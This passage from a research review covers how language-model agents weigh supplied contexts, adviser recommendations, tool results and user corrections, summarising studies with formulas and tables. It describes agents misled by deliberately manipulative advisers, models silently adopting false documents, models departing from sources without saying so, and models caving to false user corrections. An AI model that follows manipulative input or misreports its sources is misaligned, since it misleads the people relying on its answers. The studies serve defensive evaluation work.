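Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this aim "situated faithfulness". A model answers each question twice, once with a context (a supplied text) that supports the right answer and once with one that supports a wrong answer. Its score is its average accuracy across the two cases.

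A model could in principle answer every question correctly when given correct contexts. When the contexts are incorrect, it can rely only on its own knowledge, so its accuracy should not exceed its accuracy with no context, a. The highest possible score is therefore (1 + a)/2.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly unaided. If it always follows the context, it scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50%. If it always ignores the context, it scores 60%. An ideal model would accept every correct context and reject every incorrect one on questions it knows, which gives (100 + 60)/2 = 80%. (The ceiling is slightly soft. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini got 20.0% right unaided and 25.3% right with incorrect contexts. Gong and colleagues also found that a message with a wrong conclusion can contain useful reasoning.)

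Huang and colleagues tried several ways to choose between the model's answer and the context's:

- Warning: the prompt tells the model that the context may be wrong, and the model decides.
- Written comparison: the model answers once from memory and once from the context, then weighs the two answers in writing.
- Confidence threshold: software keeps the model's own answer if the model gave it a high enough probability, and otherwise uses the context's.
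- Trained comparison: the model learns from pairs of its own arguments to prefer the one that defends the right answer.

The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The last column, a calculation that is not in the paper, is the share of contexts that must be wrong before the method beats simply giving the model the context.

| Model and method | Accuracy, correct context (%) | Accuracy, incorrect context (%) | Break-even share of wrong contexts |
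|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, context only | 93 | 10 | |
| GPT-4o mini, warning | 92 | 46 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, written comparison | 87 | 52 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, confidence threshold | 81 | 52 | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B, context only | 92 | 10 | |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence threshold | 74 | 43 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained comparison | 82 | 42 | 23% |

The score assumes that half the contexts are wrong, and under that assumption all of these methods improve it substantially. The best one brought GPT-4o to about 78%, against a ceiling of 85%. But a developer would probably not keep an upstream agent that was wrong half the time. If 5% of its notes were wrong, the confidence threshold would lower GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy from 89% to 80%, while the warning would leave it roughly unchanged.

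### Training on good and bad contexts together

Newer models are harder to mislead, but misleading context still makes them less accurate. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions, with no context, misleading context, correct context or irrelevant context. GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% correctly with no context and 86.1% with misleading context. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 96.9% to 84.5%, and Seed 1.8 from 93.3% to 56.7%.

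They then trained two small models on pairs of responses, one correct and one in which the model had followed a misleading context. Each pair appeared equally often with each of the four kinds of context. Of the questions Qwen3-4B could answer unaided, it got 35.0% wrong when given a misleading context before training, and 16.3% after. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share fell from 31.5% to 20.6%. Neither model lost accuracy in the other three conditions.

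Balancing misleading and correct contexts in training seems to matter. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained only on misleading contexts, it resisted them slightly better, but its accuracy with correct contexts collapsed. Balanced training also helped more than the preference training that Yang and colleagues tried on corrupted tool returns. However, the balanced training used questions that the model could answer alone but got wrong when misled. This teaches a model to keep an answer it already has, so it is less useful for an agent that doesn't have one.

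### The vigilance harness

A harness is the software that runs a model and decides what it sees. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built one for agents that receive advice while doing a task. It sends the model three queries, each in a separate context:

- Which action does the advice recommend?
- How good is that action, from −1 (works against the task) to 1 (the best possible)? The model doesn't see the adviser's argument.
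- What would the model do without advice?

The software keeps an estimate λ, between 0 and 1, of how helpful the adviser is. It converts the rating v into a likelihood of (1 + v)/2 that the adviser means well, and uses Bayes' rule to get a new probability P. Then it moves λ part of the way towards P:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ).

If the advised action differs from the model's own choice, the software follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. For example, if λ starts at 0.5, τ is 0.7 and the model rates the advised action −0.6, then the likelihood and P are both 0.2 and λ falls to 0.41. This is below τ, so the agent keeps its own choice.

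The tests covered 24 tasks, in which agents looked for a safe download, picked a good deal from listings that included a scam, or chose a code change that fixed a security flaw. The six models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5 played the adviser, knew the right answer, and had instructions either to help or to mislead. The averages below follow from the changes that Robinson and colleagues report:

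| Set-up | Success with a misleading adviser (%) | Success with a helpful adviser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6 | 91.1 |
| Prompt warns that advice may be manipulative | 48.7 | 75.5 |
| Vigilance harness | 67.0 | 73.9 |

Without an adviser, the models succeeded 71.2% of the time. The harness therefore prevents most of the harm, but it also removes 17.2 of the 19.9 percentage points that good advice had added, so an agent that never read the advice would have done about as well on average.

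Robinson and colleagues explain that models that already do well alone have little to gain from other agents' outputs. The formula also raises trust slowly. From a starting value of 0.5, λ rises only to 0.75 after a perfect rating, and to 0.59 after a rating of 0.6, which is still below a τ of 0.7. This slow rise matters most in the shopping and code tasks, where the agent makes only one decision.

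The rule has the opposite fault when the source is trusted. If λ has climbed to 0.95 and the model rates the next advice −0.6, λ drops only to 0.91. The agent then follows advice it has just judged harmful, because the rating affects the decision only through the adviser's reputation. That may be a reasonable way to treat an adviser with bad intentions, but an upstream agent in a pipeline is more often honest and occasionally wrong.

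The ratings averaged −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, so the models could often tell the two apart when asked separately. Using each action's rating directly might work better than using it to judge the adviser.

### Confidence in a calculation

Some agents trust their tools too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write and run code while solving maths problems. In one problem, the code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning. Ignoring correct results like this accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and benchmark they analysed.

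Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration takes the model's highest predicted probability at each token of its code and computes the geometric mean. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.5, the mean is about 0.92. If the mean is 0.96 or above, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the code's result. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning.

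The method needs no training, and it raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell if the threshold was so low that the models accepted every result, or so high that they ignored correct ones. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 worked reasonably well.

This confidence score measures how sure the model was of the code it wrote, not whether the tool ran it properly. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, where the executor returned altered numbers, a model could write simple code with high confidence and receive a wrong result. The inserted sentence would then encourage the model to trust that result. Xu and colleagues have not extended the method to search engines, where a confident query is even weaker evidence that the results are right.

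### Profiles built from past answers

An agent that can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to judge how reliable its source is. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates these judgments into two stages. The model first sees only its peers' answers to five earlier questions and writes a profile of how reliable each peer is. It then receives the profile, a new question and the peers' new answers. Hiding the new question during the first stage prevents the model from judging peers by how convincing their latest answers sound.

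In the harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three were always wrong. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when peers gave answers without reasons. In the last column, the previously reliable peer is wrong and a previously unreliable one is right.

| Model | Alone (%) | Peers, no history (%) | Peers with profiles (%) | Reliable peer now wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
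| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 84.4 | 96.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 70.0 | 70.0 | 85.6 | 62.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy with profiles but lost the most accuracy when the trusted peer failed, falling far below its accuracy alone. GPT-5-mini had only small gains and losses. When all the peers were wrong on a harder set of science questions, Gemini's accuracy with one version of the profiles was 35%, compared with 90% alone. Adding its own independent answer to the input raised this to 55%.

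Profiles can also reduce accuracy when good answers are available. In a test with ordinary peers of different strengths, one version lowered Gemini's accuracy on the science questions from 92.5% to 85.0%. The drop was only three questions out of 40, and the strongest peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash, so there was little to gain.

The history does not show which past answers were right, so the model has to judge them itself. On the science questions, Gemini identified the reliable peer 92.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. A weak model is therefore least able to build a profile on the subjects where it most needs one. In a pipeline, the developer could supply answers already marked right or wrong, for example by checking a sample of earlier notes against their filings.

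Five answers also give little evidence of which agent is more reliable when the agents are closer in accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets five in a row right 77% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time does so 44% of the time.

### Acknowledging a conflict

All these methods are designed to get the final answer right. A reader may also need to know that the sources disagreed, and an agent can answer correctly without reporting the disagreement, or report it and still answer incorrectly.

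In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably state. The models usually adopted the document's answer on most of the question sets, but not on FaithEval, whose false claims are easy to spot. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. The most common failure was "silent adoption", where the model follows the document without comment. In "flagged adoption", the model mentions the conflict but still follows the document, which at least gives the reader a reason to check.

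Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, much as agents did with wrong code outputs. When the request was a realistic task, such as drafting a leaflet, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused if the stakes were high.

A model can also depart from its source without saying so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) had models summarize documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with the model's beliefs. Stronger models were generally less faithful to claims they disagreed with, and reasoning before summarizing made this worse. Training that rewards true answers could plausibly encourage this unfaithfulness unless it also rewards saying where the answer departs from the source.

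*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' "epistemic humility" separately from their accuracy. "Identify" measures whether the agent notices a conflict while working, "Solve" measures whether it then takes a new step and finishes properly, and "Escalate" measures the share of its wrong final answers that admit some remaining uncertainty. Across five combinations of model and agent software, higher accuracy went with less escalation. The fitted escalation rate fell from about 38% for the least accurate results to under 10% for the most accurate. This may partly be a selection effect, since the errors a good agent still makes are probably the most convincing ones.

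Adding a short request for humility to the prompt led GPT-5 to flag more of its wrong answers. On one set of research questions, the share of wrong answers that carried a warning (the escalation rate) rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The escalation rate ignores correct answers, so an agent that attached a warning to everything would score 100%. A developer would also want to know how often correct answers carry a warning.

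### Valid and false corrections

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measure both sides. Simulated users challenged seven models on questions that each model had consistently answered right or consistently answered wrong, using the same pressure each time. H is the share of valid corrections that the model accepted, and F is the share of false ones. Two numbers from signal detection theory summarize them:

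d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates valid from false challenges better. A negative c means it gives way easily.

Suppose one agent accepts 84% of valid corrections and 16% of false ones, and another accepts 98% of valid corrections and 50% of false ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they discriminate equally well. But c is 0 for the first agent and about −1 for the second, which accepts corrections much more readily. Someone who compared only how often they accept false corrections would wrongly conclude that the first agent discriminates better.

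The two GPT-6 models did best, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. Llama 3.3 70B deferred to the user in 96% to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. Citing a textbook, which the models could not look up, made five of the seven more likely to defer and four of them worse at telling when the user was right.

Telling Llama to change an answer only on evidence that survives a second look cut its acceptance of false challenges based on claimed authority from 97% to 11%, but also cut its acceptance of valid ones from 99% to 38%. The same instruction made GPT-6 Luna accept fewer challenges without making it better at telling valid ones from false ones. A test that used only false challenges would have made the instruction look successful.

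The models did much better when they had something to check claims against. In a customer-support task, a system message showed whether the user had passed verification. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never changed an account without valid verification, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. These experiments used human-style pressure rather than reports from other agents, but an agent similarly has nothing to check against when a handoff cites a document it can't open.

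### What each method needs

In the cost example, the downstream agent has the note with the wrong $66 million and cannot open the filing. The table shows what each approach would have to work with:

| Approach | What it needs | With only the note |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the context with the model's own answer | Stored knowledge that covers the question | The agent has no figure of its own |
| Vigilance harness | Enough knowledge to rate an action and to choose one unaided | A 32% rise is as believable as a 20% rise |
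| Confidence in the code | Access to token probabilities, and a tool and inputs that are right | The division is easy, so confidence is high |
| Reliability profile | Past answers from the same source and a way to mark them | The profile shows how often notes are wrong, but not whether this one is |
| Independent check | The filing or other separate evidence | The agent has nothing to compare |

More careful reasoning can't fill this gap. Suppose a second company's costs really did rise from $50 million to $66 million, so its note is correct. If the two notes look the same and the agent knows nothing else about either company, it has no basis for treating them differently. A policy that makes it reject 30% of such notes when they are wrong will also make it reject 30% when they are right.

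The formulas give the same result for an agent with no relevant knowledge. Its a is zero, so its situated faithfulness can't exceed (1 + 0)/2 = 50%, which it reaches by accepting every note. Its d′ is also zero, and a stricter prompt can change only c. A track record is still useful because it can show that one upstream agent is better than another, or that errors are common enough to justify checking. But if 5% of an agent's notes are wrong and all its notes look alike, the record implies the same 5% chance of error for each one.

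The agent can still attribute the figure to the note and say that it could not confirm the figure. If the developer provides the filing, the agent can tell the two companies apart, and a method for weighing the note against other evidence can use the filing.
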